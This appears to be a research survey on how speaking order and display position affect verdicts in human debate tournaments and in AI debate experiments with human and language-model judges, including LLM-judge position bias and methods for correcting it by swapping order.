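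A speaking-position effect should behave differently from a gender effect, because debaters change sides during a tournament while their gender stays the same. Matching debaters by record makes debates closer, and a small advantage is more likely to decide a close debate than a lopsided one. Pooling early and late rounds could therefore understate how much order matters between evenly matched debaters.

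The Lincoln-Douglas records in that analysis would allow a large study of win rates by side, but the published results cover gender. For college Lincoln-Douglas, UNLV describes a dataset by Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer that covers twelve years and includes a test for side bias. Neither dataset can isolate the effect of the last word, because the affirmative always opens and closes, and always has the shorter speeches in between. A high win rate for the affirmative might come from any of these or from the topics.

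Results from online debates are similarly hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues also collected 100 debates from DebateArt, a site where two users post written arguments in turn and other users vote on the winner. The side arguing against the topic won 56, the side arguing for it won 37, and 7 were ties. The side arguing against therefore won 60% of the debates that had a winner, which is close to the result for the last side in the Engel experiments on criminal evidence. But Liang and colleagues counted wins by side, not by who posted last, and the user who starts a debate writes the topic and may take either side. People who like arguing may well propose claims that are hard to defend, which would favor the side arguing against. Debates with forfeited turns were left out, so missing arguments don't explain the gap.

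### Experienced and lay judges of the same debates

In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, Barnes tested whether trained judges see debates differently from ordinary listeners. In 2014, a tournament for 16 elite British Parliamentary teams added panels of lay judges to its 20 preliminary debates. The lay judges were 40 volunteers with no experience of competitive speaking and about half an hour of instruction. Each panel of three watched a debate in silence and ranked the teams without consulting the experienced judges in the same room.

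Both groups tended to favour the closing opposition and mark down the opening government. The lay judges did so more strongly, so the pattern probably doesn't come from habits that judges pick up on the debating circuit. Both groups heard the same speeches by the same teams, so neither the motion nor team strength can explain the difference between them. Barnes found much the same zigzag between government and opposition in seven years of results from this tournament and in the 2014 world championship.

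The zigzag also appeared in 2023, with each opposition team ahead of the government team that spoke just before it. The closing opposition's result, however, was good in the 2014 tournament and mediocre in 2023. Twenty debates are too few to conclude much from that difference. With five rounds and four positions, every team also had to repeat at least one position, so differences in team strength may not have cancelled out.

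The lay judges' stronger preference for the last team is the more useful finding for AI debate, where the judge may know little about debating or the topic. But it is a tendency in a small sample, and Barnes reports no significance test for it. The two kinds of judges also agreed fairly often. In 44% of cases, their panels' rankings were identical or differed only in the order of one pair of teams.

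### No new arguments in the last speech

Debaters expect judges to ignore new arguments in the final speech because the other side can't answer them. The NSDA's event rules for policy, Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum set speech times and order but don't include this convention, so enforcement depends largely on the judge. Arbeeny calls new arguments in the last speech a breach of the rules that brings "almost no repercussions". Debaters complain afterwards that the other team "went new in the two" (the two-minute final speech), but the complaint comes too late if the judge didn't notice.

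New arguments in the last speech are hard to notice because the judge has to compare it with everything said earlier, usually from handwritten notes. Barnes's lay judges were instructed to accept or reject a claim as an ordinary educated person would, and had no rule about new arguments. The lack of a rule might be one reason they liked the closing opposition so much, though Barnes didn't test this.

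It isn't always clear what counts as new, either. In the holiday debate, Bob's closing remark about expedited passport service is a new fact, but it also answers Alice's last objection. If the judge allows it, Alice can't challenge it, but barring it would punish Bob for answering her. The rule also restricts material for being new, whether or not it is wrong or misleading.

When judges do enforce the rule, the last speaker can't use the move that gave them the advantage in feature debate, which was to choose a fact after seeing all of the opponent's. But one side still gets the last chance to introduce new material. If judges accept new arguments only in the opening half of a policy debate (the four eight-minute speeches), the negative gets that chance, while the affirmative gets the last word. In a simple sequential debate, the same debater has both advantages. Public Forum also gives both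 to one side, the second team. According to Arbeeny, a team's final speech can use only the attacking points from its summary, and the second team gives the later summary as well as the later final speech.

The last speaker also keeps some advantages that a ban on new arguments cannot remove. The first team has to commit itself in its final speech, and the second team can then answer that speech, pick the earlier argument on which it is furthest ahead, and explain why that argument should decide the debate. It can also exaggerate how badly the first team handled a point. None of this introduces new material, and a judge would have to reread the debate to correct for it.

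The NSDA has a remedy for false evidence that doesn't require another speech. Debaters must be able to produce their sources on request, and a coach or judge can give notice of a formal complaint about distorted or non-existent evidence up to 20 minutes after the debate. If tournament officials uphold the complaint, the offender loses the debate and may be disqualified. If they reject it, the side that made it loses. The procedure gives the first team some protection against a lie in the last speech, whereas feature debate rules out such lies.

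## Experiments on speaking first or second in AI debates

AI debates should be better than tournaments for studying speaking order, because a researcher can run the same question hundreds of times and change only who goes first. Most experiments so far have also changed other things. One experiment found no difference between turn styles, others found that AI judges favour the second speaker, and one found that people favour the first.

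### The 2024 results

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous turns on tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the two turn styles.

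That result doesn't show whether speaking last is an advantage, because a bias towards the first or second speaker can cancel out of the average. The test mainly shows that neither turn style gave these judges a noticeably more informative debate. To find an advantage for the second speaker, Kenton and colleagues would have had to count how often the judge sided with that speaker. They used a similar measure in a separate check on answer order, averaging the position of the answer that the judge chose. A value of 1.5 meant no preference, and the judges often departed from it, more so in debates than in other formats. The same average taken over the speakers in the sequential debates would have shown whether the second speaker had an advantage. A value of 1.6, for example, would mean that the second speaker won 60% of the time.

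The judges may also have been too weak for rebuttals to matter much. When Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one, accuracy barely changed, even though debaters cannot rebut each other in a single simultaneous round. They also read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. A judge that ignores a good rebuttal in the second round will probably ignore one in the last turn too, though it could still favour whoever spoke last for reasons unrelated to the argument.

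*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Xinyi Liu, Pinxin Liu and Hangfeng He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked to pick the winners of debates, both tended to choose the side that spoke last. That preference could come from that side's better arguments, from the other side's lack of a reply, or from the display order.

### Second speakers in debates on subjective questions

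Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, counted wins by position. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a student taking an online exam should search the internet for answers, and some were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models for their own views on each question several times, in different wordings, and kept only the 145 questions on which all four were consistent.

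The four debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model debated each of the others, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged every debate. In the sequential format, each pair debated each question twice so that each model opened once. This made 290 debates for each of the six pairings, or 1,740 in total.

If position made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates in a pairing. A statistically significant advantage at the usual 5% level takes about 163 wins, or 56%. The second speaker won more than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Carro and colleagues report that chance would very rarely produce such results.

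That exception was also the most lopsided pairing, since o3 won 76% of its sequential debates against Gemini. Order changes the result less when one debater is much stronger, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose speaking second multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.5 compared with a neutral position, and speaking first divides them by 1.5. Between equal debaters, the second speaker then wins 60% of the time. If one debater would win 76% of the time from a neutral position, the second speaker still wins about 57% of the time, averaged over both speaking orders, so the mismatch removes only a small part of the effect. One odd result among six pairings doesn't need much explanation.

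Turn style also changed how persuasive some of the models looked. Carro and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, a score from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. GPT-4o was 53 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates and 6 points behind it in sequential ones, which by their formula means winning about 58% and 49% of debates against Gemini. Each model opened half of its sequential debates, so the change can't be explained by one model getting the better speaking position more often. Gemini may be better at using what it has just read, or GPT-4o may be worse at writing an opening that will be attacked immediately.

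### How the choice of stance could produce the same result

Before each of these sequential debates, the model that would speak first chose which stance to defend and its opponent took the other, so sides were not assigned at random. Carro and colleagues also gave the first speaker a description of the judge, written to conflict with that model's own beliefs, to test whether models would stick to their beliefs or side with the judge.

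The models mostly chose the side that suited the judge described to them. In one example, a model puts duty ahead of retribution, but the description presents the judge as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. A model trying to win will tend to choose the vigilante side. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received that description and had instructions to be objective.

So the opener often picked its side to suit a judge who was not actually present, and the second speaker got the side that the opener would have chosen based on its own beliefs. This could help the second speaker in two ways. The judge may share the opener's belief, since AI models often give similar answers to questions like the one about cheating in an exam. If the second speaker also shares that belief, it argues for something it believes, which Carro and colleagues found makes a model more persuasive.

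The judge strongly favored one stance on most questions. Each question had 12 sequential debates, and on average 85.9% of the verdicts on a question, or about 10 of 12, went to the same side. Random verdicts would give about 61% rather than 50%, because the figure counts whichever side won more debates. Most of this agreement was not due to a bias towards the second speaker, which could have contributed if the second speaker usually held the same stance. Agreement was nearly as high, at 84.5%, in the simultaneous debates, where both models argued both sides and the judge saw the arguments in both orders.

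A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that order has no effect at all and that the judge picks its favoured stance 85.9% of the time. Let c be the share of debates in which the opener holds the stance that the judge disfavours. The second speaker then wins

0.859 × c + 0.141 × (1 − c)

of the debates. If c is 50%, that comes to 50%. If c is 60%, the second speaker wins 57%, already enough for a significant result in 290 debates, and at 70% it wins 64%. The openers would only have had to misjudge the judge somewhat more often than not.

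The same figures also limit how much speaking order alone could have affected the verdicts. If each stance had been argued first and second equally often, and a judge gave 85.9% of its verdicts to one stance, the second speaker could have won at most about 64% of the time, even if every verdict for the other stance came when it was argued second.

Carro and colleagues argue that assignment can't explain the imbalance, because each model takes a turn at opening. Taking turns accounts for differences in strength between the models, but not for stance, because whichever model opens still holds the side it chose. This confound could also have made the advantage of speaking second look smaller than it is, if the judge happened to agree with the stances that the openers chose. Nobody measured the judge's own views, so the direction of the effect is uncertain, though the design makes it more likely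 that the second speaker benefited.

The data would allow a cleaner test using only the questions on which the two models, each asked to choose a side as the opener, picked opposite sides. Each model then defended the same side in both debates, and only the speaking order changed. If the second speaker won both debates on these questions more often than the first speaker did, neither the side defended nor the strength of the models could be the reason. The published test pools these questions with those on which both models chose the same side.

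The result, which comes from a single judge model, is therefore good evidence that something in this setup favoured the second speaker, but much weaker evidence that speaking second was the cause.

### People judging detective debates

In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, human judges favored the side that spoke first. Their accuracy was 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

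Each debate had six turns. First, each side retold the events of the story, choosing the facts that suited it but making no accusation. Each side then accused its suspect and, finally, gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them. They had to open the turns in order but could go back to earlier ones. They earned a small bonus for naming the side that accused the real culprit.

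In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. In the four debates without rewriting, one for each story, speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, although only 72 people judged these debates. They chose the first speaker 71% of the time. In the other debates, judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker's text had been rewritten and 50% when the second speaker's had. The rewriting helped the second speaker but gave the first speaker no visible extra benefit.

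The first speaker won 61% of all verdicts, 11 percentage points above an even split. Deliberate manipulations, such as using jargon, moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them. If the order effect is real, speaking first helped a debater at least as much as these manipulations did.

### Was it the order or the story?

Liu and colleagues write that they balanced speaking order so that position could be studied without confounding, but they fixed the order within each of the four stories. The experiment therefore compares two stories with two others, while the statistical test (p < 0.001) treats the 369 judges as independent evidence.

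Among judges who explained their verdicts in writing, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. There are six ways to choose two stories from four, so if order made no difference, a random choice would still put the truthful side first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The evidence that order affects accuracy is therefore much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

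The paper also reports votes from the website the stories come from, where readers of the full text vote on who did it. These votes give a rough measure of how hard each mystery is. Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge all 68 debates while preparing the experiment. The table's results for readers and AI judges are calculated from the published counts. The readers' column gives the real culprit's share of the "guilty" votes against the two suspects in the debate.

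| Story | Truthful side spoke | Readers of the full story | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |

The quarterback and trophy stories were about equally easy for readers, and the necklace and briefcase stories about equally hard. In both pairs, the human judges did better on the story where the truthful side spoke first, by 21 and 37 percentage points. Those two stories don't seem to have been easier than their counterparts, which makes a real order effect more plausible.

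These debates may still have been easier. The judges saw only the evidence that the debaters selected, and some kinds of evidence helped more than others. In the necklace story, the culprit's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. In the briefcase and trophy stories, judges hardly ever cited physical evidence and tended to go by a suspect's manner or opportunity. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of speaking order.

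The AI judges also did better on one story in each matched pair, but it was the one where the truthful side spoke second. They chose the first speaker 40% of the time over all 68 debates, and 9 times out of 24 in the four debates without manipulation. People and models read the same transcripts, so order or evidence can explain the opposite results only if the two groups responded to it differently. People may favour the first speaker and AI judges the second, or people may have given the carpet marks more weight than the models did. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare human and AI judges but left the comparison out of their analysis. They had also used the AI verdicts to decide which manipulated debates to keep, so the models' figures are only suggestive.

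Researchers could settle most of this by generating each debate again with the other side opening and showing each version to half of the judges.

### What the second speaker could see

The detective debates also differ from the 2025 debates of Carro and colleagues, in which the second speaker could tailor every reply to the opener's latest statement. Liu and colleagues removed most of that advantage. They told the model writing each accusation not to answer the other side at all. Rebuttals did answer the opponent's case, but they worked from a fixed plan of what the opponent would argue, and the model was told to ignore the opponent's actual wording.

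The last word also gave less of an advantage, because a rebuttal could reinterpret the evidence but not introduce more. Many debating judges apply a similar rule against new arguments in final speeches. The second speaker still spoke last, with no reply from the opponent, but had little opportunity to exploit this.

The judges knew nothing about the case until they heard the first speaker's account. Debaters in most AI experiments don't get to introduce the facts this way. If people fit later evidence into the first coherent story they hear, this format gives the first speaker a large advantage. In an exam-cheating dilemma, by contrast, the question contains all the facts, and an opening speech can only argue about them.

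These differences could explain why one experiment favoured the second speaker and the other the first, even if human and AI judges don't generally differ. The first speaker gains when they open the debate by telling the judge what happened, and the second speaker gains when they can tailor replies to what the opponent has just written. No experiment has varied these two features independently, so this explanation remains a guess.

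### Judges who already have an opinion

Knowing what the judge thought before the debate would have helped in both experiments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected this information in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

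Accuracy doesn't show which speaker benefited, but the before-and-after design is well suited to finding out. Researchers can compare how often judges switch to the second speaker's side with how often they switch to the first speaker's. That way, they don't mistake a judge's existing preference for an effect of order. If Carro and colleagues had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for its view on each dilemma before the debates, they could have checked whether it usually favored the second speaker's side from the start.

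Speaking order may have only a limited effect when judges arrive with opinions. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, about 26% of the judgements changed from true to false or the reverse. If half of the judges started on the second speaker's side and every change favoured that speaker, the second speaker would end with 76% of the verdicts. The real figure would be lower because some people change their minds for good reasons. Judges who know nothing about the case, like those in the detective debates, have no prior opinion to limit the effect of order.

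Asking a judge for a first answer may make the judge react more strongly to what comes next, as people did in some of the psychology experiments after stating an opinion halfway through. Asking before either side has spoken is probably safer, since it doesn't single out one debater's statement, but that is untested here.

Rahman and colleagues also gave the judge a turn in each of the three rounds, after debater A and then debater B had spoken, to question either of them. A judge who suspects that B misrepresented A in the first round can ask A about it. Neither debater can answer after the third round, so the judge's questions reduce the problem of unanswered statements in the first two rounds but not in the third, where it is worst.

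### When the debaters decide among themselves

Researchers also use "debate" for discussions in which several AI models try to solve a problem together, without an outside judge. Speaking order matters there too, but the first speaker has the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model. The three answered multiple-choice questions in a fixed speaking order for four rounds, each seeing everything said before its turn. The majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

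Xu and colleagues had a stronger model speak either before or after two weaker ones. They tested ten combinations of models on about 800 questions from four sets, mostly in science and mathematics. To measure influence, they took the questions on which the weak and strong models had given different answers when asked alone, and checked whose answer the group ended up with. When the stronger model spoke last, it had substantially less influence and the group got fewer questions right.

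This is not evidence against a last-word advantage in judged debates, where the debaters have fixed sides. The prompts used by Carro and colleagues explicitly forbade debaters to concede. In a cooperating group, the models can change their answers, and an early speaker can persuade the others before they commit to one. When the stronger model goes last, it faces two copies of the same weaker model that have probably already agreed with each other, so the effect of going last is mixed up with the effect of facing a majority.

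Speaking last also gives the stronger model almost no advantage in such a group, because the other two have already given their final answers. In a judged debate, the person or model judging decides after the last statement.

Another result from Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they changed the instructions of the stronger model in the last seat to make it less agreeable, it regained some of its influence and the group's accuracy improved. The stronger model had apparently been giving in too easily, which a debater with an assigned side cannot do.

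They also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that agents' independently written views had more influence when they came later in the text that the other agents read. The study varied the order of finished statements on the page, not the order in which the agents spoke, so the same group of models could easily still favour the first speaker in a conversation.

### The results side by side

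The table shows the direction of each result. None of these experiments isolates the advantage of having the last word. In each of the two with the clearest win rates by position, the stance or the story could also explain the result.

| Study | Who decides | Task | Turn style | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI models of varying strength | Questions with a right answer | Sequential compared with simultaneous | Judge accuracy | No significant difference, which leaves a bias towards either speaker possible |
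| Liu, Liu and He, 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Picking the winner of a debate | Alternating | Side chosen | Towards the side that concludes |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 145 subjective questions | Sequential | Win rate by position | Towards the second speaker in five of six pairings; the choice of stance may contribute |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 369 people | Four detective stories | Alternating, with replies to a planned case | Accuracy by position of the truthful side | Towards the first speaker; the stories may contribute |
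| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Six AI models | The same debates | The same | Share of verdicts for the first speaker (40%) | Towards the second speaker; the stories may contribute |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | The three debaters, by majority vote | Multiple-choice questions | Sequential, four rounds | Whose original answer prevails | Towards the first speaker |

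## Which argument the judge reads first

Even with simultaneous turns, the judge reads one argument before the other and may favour an answer because of where it appears. This position bias is easier to measure than the other order effects because an experimenter can swap the two arguments and show the judge the same text again.

Researchers noticed position bias almost as soon as they began using language models as judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, traces the finding to two papers from 2023. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers agreed well with people's overall, but that the answers' position and length also influenced them. Peiyi Wang and colleagues proposed judging each pair in both orders to correct for this bias.

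### How strongly recent judges lean

The largest recent test is in Norman, Rivera and Hughes's *Reliability without Validity* (2026). In March and April 2026, they had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time.

| Judge | Share of verdicts for the position it favoured |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% |
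| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% |

Small, cheap models tended to show the most order bias, but GPT-5.4 showed more than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models, so these models might show less bias in normal use.

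A judge's order bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks nearly balanced in the table, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, its answer depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second text in both orders for 794 of them and the first text in both orders for one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second text there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased judge in the table, chose the top reply 52.4% of the time when comparing spoken replies in *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This bias was small but significant, and the human judges showed none.

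Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini leaned the other way, mostly choosing the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024), with 50 trials per question. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is compatible with no lean. The two models differ by only four questions, and GPT-4o-mini's result is hard to interpret. Yagubyan randomised the order in every trial, so a judge that considered only content should have picked the first-shown answer about half the time on each question. Yet on eight questions GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials. Either it ignored the content of those answers completely, or the labels stood for particular answers rather than positions, and the count of 21 partly reflects which answers it preferred.

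An overall lean can also understate how often order matters. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first-shown answer in both orders, and s the share on which it picks the second-shown answer in both. Leaving ties aside,

share of verdicts for the first position = 1/2 + (f − s)/2,

while the share of pairs on which the verdict flips is f + s. A judge with f = s = 10% has no lean, but order decides a fifth of its verdicts.

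Flip rates vary even more than leans. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for flips and found a median rate of 9% on chatbot answers and 17% on harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38% on the harder set, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges rated answers containing advertising and could declare ties, an average of 31% of verdicts were inconsistent after the answers swapped places. The highest rate comes from long texts, and debate transcripts are also long. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs.

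Asking the judge again with the arguments in the same order doesn't reveal this lean. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest lean of the 21 judges, yet it scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreeing with itself across repeated runs.

### When position decides the verdict

Position bias mostly affects judgments when the two sides are closely matched. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), AI judges chose which of two texts students would find easier, and the bias appeared mostly on pairs of similar difficulty. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise describes the bias as strongest when answers differ little in quality.

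A simple model shows why. Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the truth by 0.3 in log-odds, and whichever side the judge reads first gains 0.5. The judge picks the answer with the higher total.

| What the judge reads | Log-odds for the truth | Probability given to the truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth first | 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.8 | 69% | Right |
| Truth second | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 45% | Wrong |
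| Average of the two | +0.3 | 57% | Right |

If the argument for the true answer had been stronger by 2, the totals would have been 2.5 in one order and 1.5 in the other, and the judge would have been right both times. Position can change the verdict only when its effect is larger than the difference in strength between the two arguments.

Averaging the two orders works here because the judge gives a probability. Two verdicts without probabilities, one for each side, would only produce a tie. Averaging can't correct for misleading arguments. If the arguments favoured the falsehood by 0.3, the average would be −0.3 and the judge would be wrong. The order bias cancels exactly only if coming first helps both sides equally.

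### How Khan and colleagues swapped the sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argue over a question about it before a judge who hadn't. The debate had three rounds, and the debaters made their arguments simultaneously in each. Each AI judge read the finished debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Answer B became answer A, and the arguments for it moved to the top of every round under the name "Debater A".

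If one debater had written "Bob is wrong about his second quotation", exchanging the debaters' names in the transcript would have made it unclear who said what. Khan and colleagues therefore kept names and answer letters out of the debaters' prompts, so that neither would appear in the arguments. They couldn't do this when the judge asked questions during the debate, because people naturally address a debater by name or letter, so they had to run those debates twice.

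GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest bias. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever a swap reversed its verdict, and its confidence did fall on average. But in 25% of cases, apparently of the reversals, it was over 98% confident in both verdicts. A confidence of 98% is a log-odds of 3.9, so in the model above, position would have to be worth at least 3.9 in those cases. GPT-4-Turbo was generally overconfident, which exaggerates that number, but a high confidence score didn't mean that the verdict would stay the same after a swap.

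The paper describes its human judges' position bias as minimal, although one passage describes it as equal to GPT-4-Turbo's. People show order effects in surveys and mock trials, but usually when they are given lists, spoken options or evidence in stages.

The swap also changes two things at once, because the answer the judge reads first is always labelled A. A bias towards the letter A would produce the same results as a bias towards whichever answer came first. An early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions chose A every time.

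### Why Kenton and colleagues found the swap unnecessary

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether using both orders was worth the extra work. Their judges often favoured one position, but using both orders gave the same mean accuracy and the same average position of the chosen answer as using a single random order. It reduced the variance only slightly, so they concluded that randomising was enough.

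Simple arithmetic predicts this result. If a judge is right 80% of the time when it reads the truth first and 60% when it reads the truth second, its accuracy is 70% when it judges every debate in both orders and about 70% when the order is random. Neither method changes how the judge reads, so its average lean also stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, citing private communication, that Khan and colleagues always showed the correct answer first in their single-order runs. This makes the advice from Khan and colleagues easier to understand. The judge in the example would then have scored 80%, and swapping the order would have lowered the score to an accurate 70%. Swapping corrects the error caused by a fixed order, which a random order doesn't have.

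To reverse the order, Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same statements again, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate. Part of the small reduction in variance may therefore have come from having a second debate to judge.

Kenton and colleagues scored the two verdicts on each question separately and averaged the scores. They didn't test combining the judge's probabilities into a single verdict, which gave the right answer in the log-odds example. Suppose the verdict depends on the order in 40 questions out of 100, and the arguments slightly favour the truth in 28 of those. Scoring the verdicts separately gives an average of 20 right out of the 40, as does choosing the order at random. Combining the probabilities first would give 28.

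### Random order or a full swap

| | One random order | Both orders, scored separately | Both orders, combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge readings per debate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Where the bias cancels | Across many debates | Within each debate | Within each debate |
| Verdict when position outweighs a slight lead for the truth | Right half the time | One right, one wrong | Right |

For measuring average accuracy, random order is usually the better value if more debates are available. Let p be the accuracy, c the share of questions that order decides, and N the number of debates. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same page, the variance of the estimate is

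- p(1 − p)/N with one random order;
- [p(1 − p) − c/4]/N with both orders scored separately.

If the judge's accuracy is 70% (p), order decides 20% of the questions (c) and there are 100 debates (N), the standard error is 4.6 percentage points when the judge reads each debate once in a random order, and 4.0 when it reads each debate in both orders. Using the second hundred readings on new debates instead would lower the standard error to 3.2. At this accuracy, reading the same debates twice gives a smaller standard error than reading new ones only if order decides more than 42% of the questions.

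But generating a new debate takes far more computation than having the judge read an existing one again. Each of Khan and colleagues' debates contained six statements, and in the main runs the debaters drafted 16 versions of each and kept the most persuasive. Carro and colleagues also used the swap in 2026, to turn 100 pairs of claims into 200 debates. The swap also shows which individual verdicts depend on order, which a random order can't do. That matters if someone will act on a particular verdict.

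In training, a fixed order is the worst choice because it rewards one side for its position every time. With a random order, a debater can't plan around the bias because it doesn't know where its argument will appear. How much it helps to judge each debate in both orders depends on the type of reward. If the reward is the judge's probability, the truthful debater in the log-odds example receives 0.69 or 0.45 under a random order, an average of 0.57. Averaging both orders gives 0.57 every time, which reduces noise without changing what the debater learns. If the reward is all or nothing, the truthful debater and the liar each win half the time under a random order, so the reward doesn't favor honesty. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner would reward the truthful debater.

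If the judge already votes several times on each debate, swapping the order requires no extra votes, since half of the votes can use each order. Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. Casting all 11 votes in the same order would reduce random noise but not the bias from the order.

Developers can also try to correct the judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes training methods that reward judges for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct. The reward for correctness is necessary because a judge that always chose the longer argument would also be consistent. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose estimating the bias statistically and removing it from the results, which takes far less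 computation than running more comparisons. In the log-odds example, this would mean subtracting 0.5 from the side that the judge read first. But GPT-4o-mini's lean varies between tasks, so an estimate from one task could make the results less accurate on another.

### Why a sequential transcript cannot be swapped

All of this assumes that the judge can read the two arguments in a round in either order. This is true of a simultaneous debate, where replies to earlier rounds still come after the statements they answer.

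In a sequential debate, the second statement may reply to the first, so swapping them can break the conversation. If Bob's remark about expedited passport service came before Alice's objection in the holiday debate, he would be solving a problem nobody had raised, and Alice would seem to ignore his solution. A judge who sided with Alice in one order and Bob in the other might be reacting to the broken conversation rather than to which statement came first.

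Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, found signs that models depend on the flow of a discussion. They asked models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength and compared the results with a ranking calculated from the attack and support relationships between the arguments. They then rearranged the arguments for one model, Llama 3 70B, without changing those relationships. With the most detailed prompt, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on a set of online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the jury arguments in *Twelve Angry Men*. The size of the drop may not carry over to judged debates, because the model wasn't choosing a winner and the rearrangement was more thorough than a swap within each round.

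A researcher can still swap the answer letters in a sequential debate without moving the statements. That would show whether the judge prefers the letter A, but not whether it prefers what it reads first or last. To reverse the reading order, the researcher has to run the debate again with the other side opening.

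## Unequal numbers of turns

Showing the judge both display orders corrects for where an argument appears, but not for one debater having said more. A debater can have more turns or more words than the other. If the debaters alternate and the total number of turns is odd, the same debater also has both the first and the last turn.

These advantages can occur separately. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, the affirmative has an extra speech but no extra time. In policy debate, the affirmative speaks first and last but has the same number of speeches as the negative. An American prosecutor's rebuttal gives the prosecution both an extra turn and the last word, and the ABA design gives Alice both too. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also gave Alice more room to write. They limited Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal to 50 to 150 words but set no such limit on her solution.

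### What one extra argument can do

Suppose the arguments are independent evidence, the case in which speaking order makes no difference in feature debate. The first side's arguments have strengths of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 in log-odds, and the second side's have strengths of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The judge starts undecided, and each side makes one argument per turn, beginning with its strongest.

| Turns (first side, second side) | Final log-odds for the first side | Probability that the first side is right |
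|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2, 2 | 1.6 − 1.9 = −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 3, 2 | 2.0 − 1.9 = +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 3, 3 (full hearing) | 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 | 0.40 |

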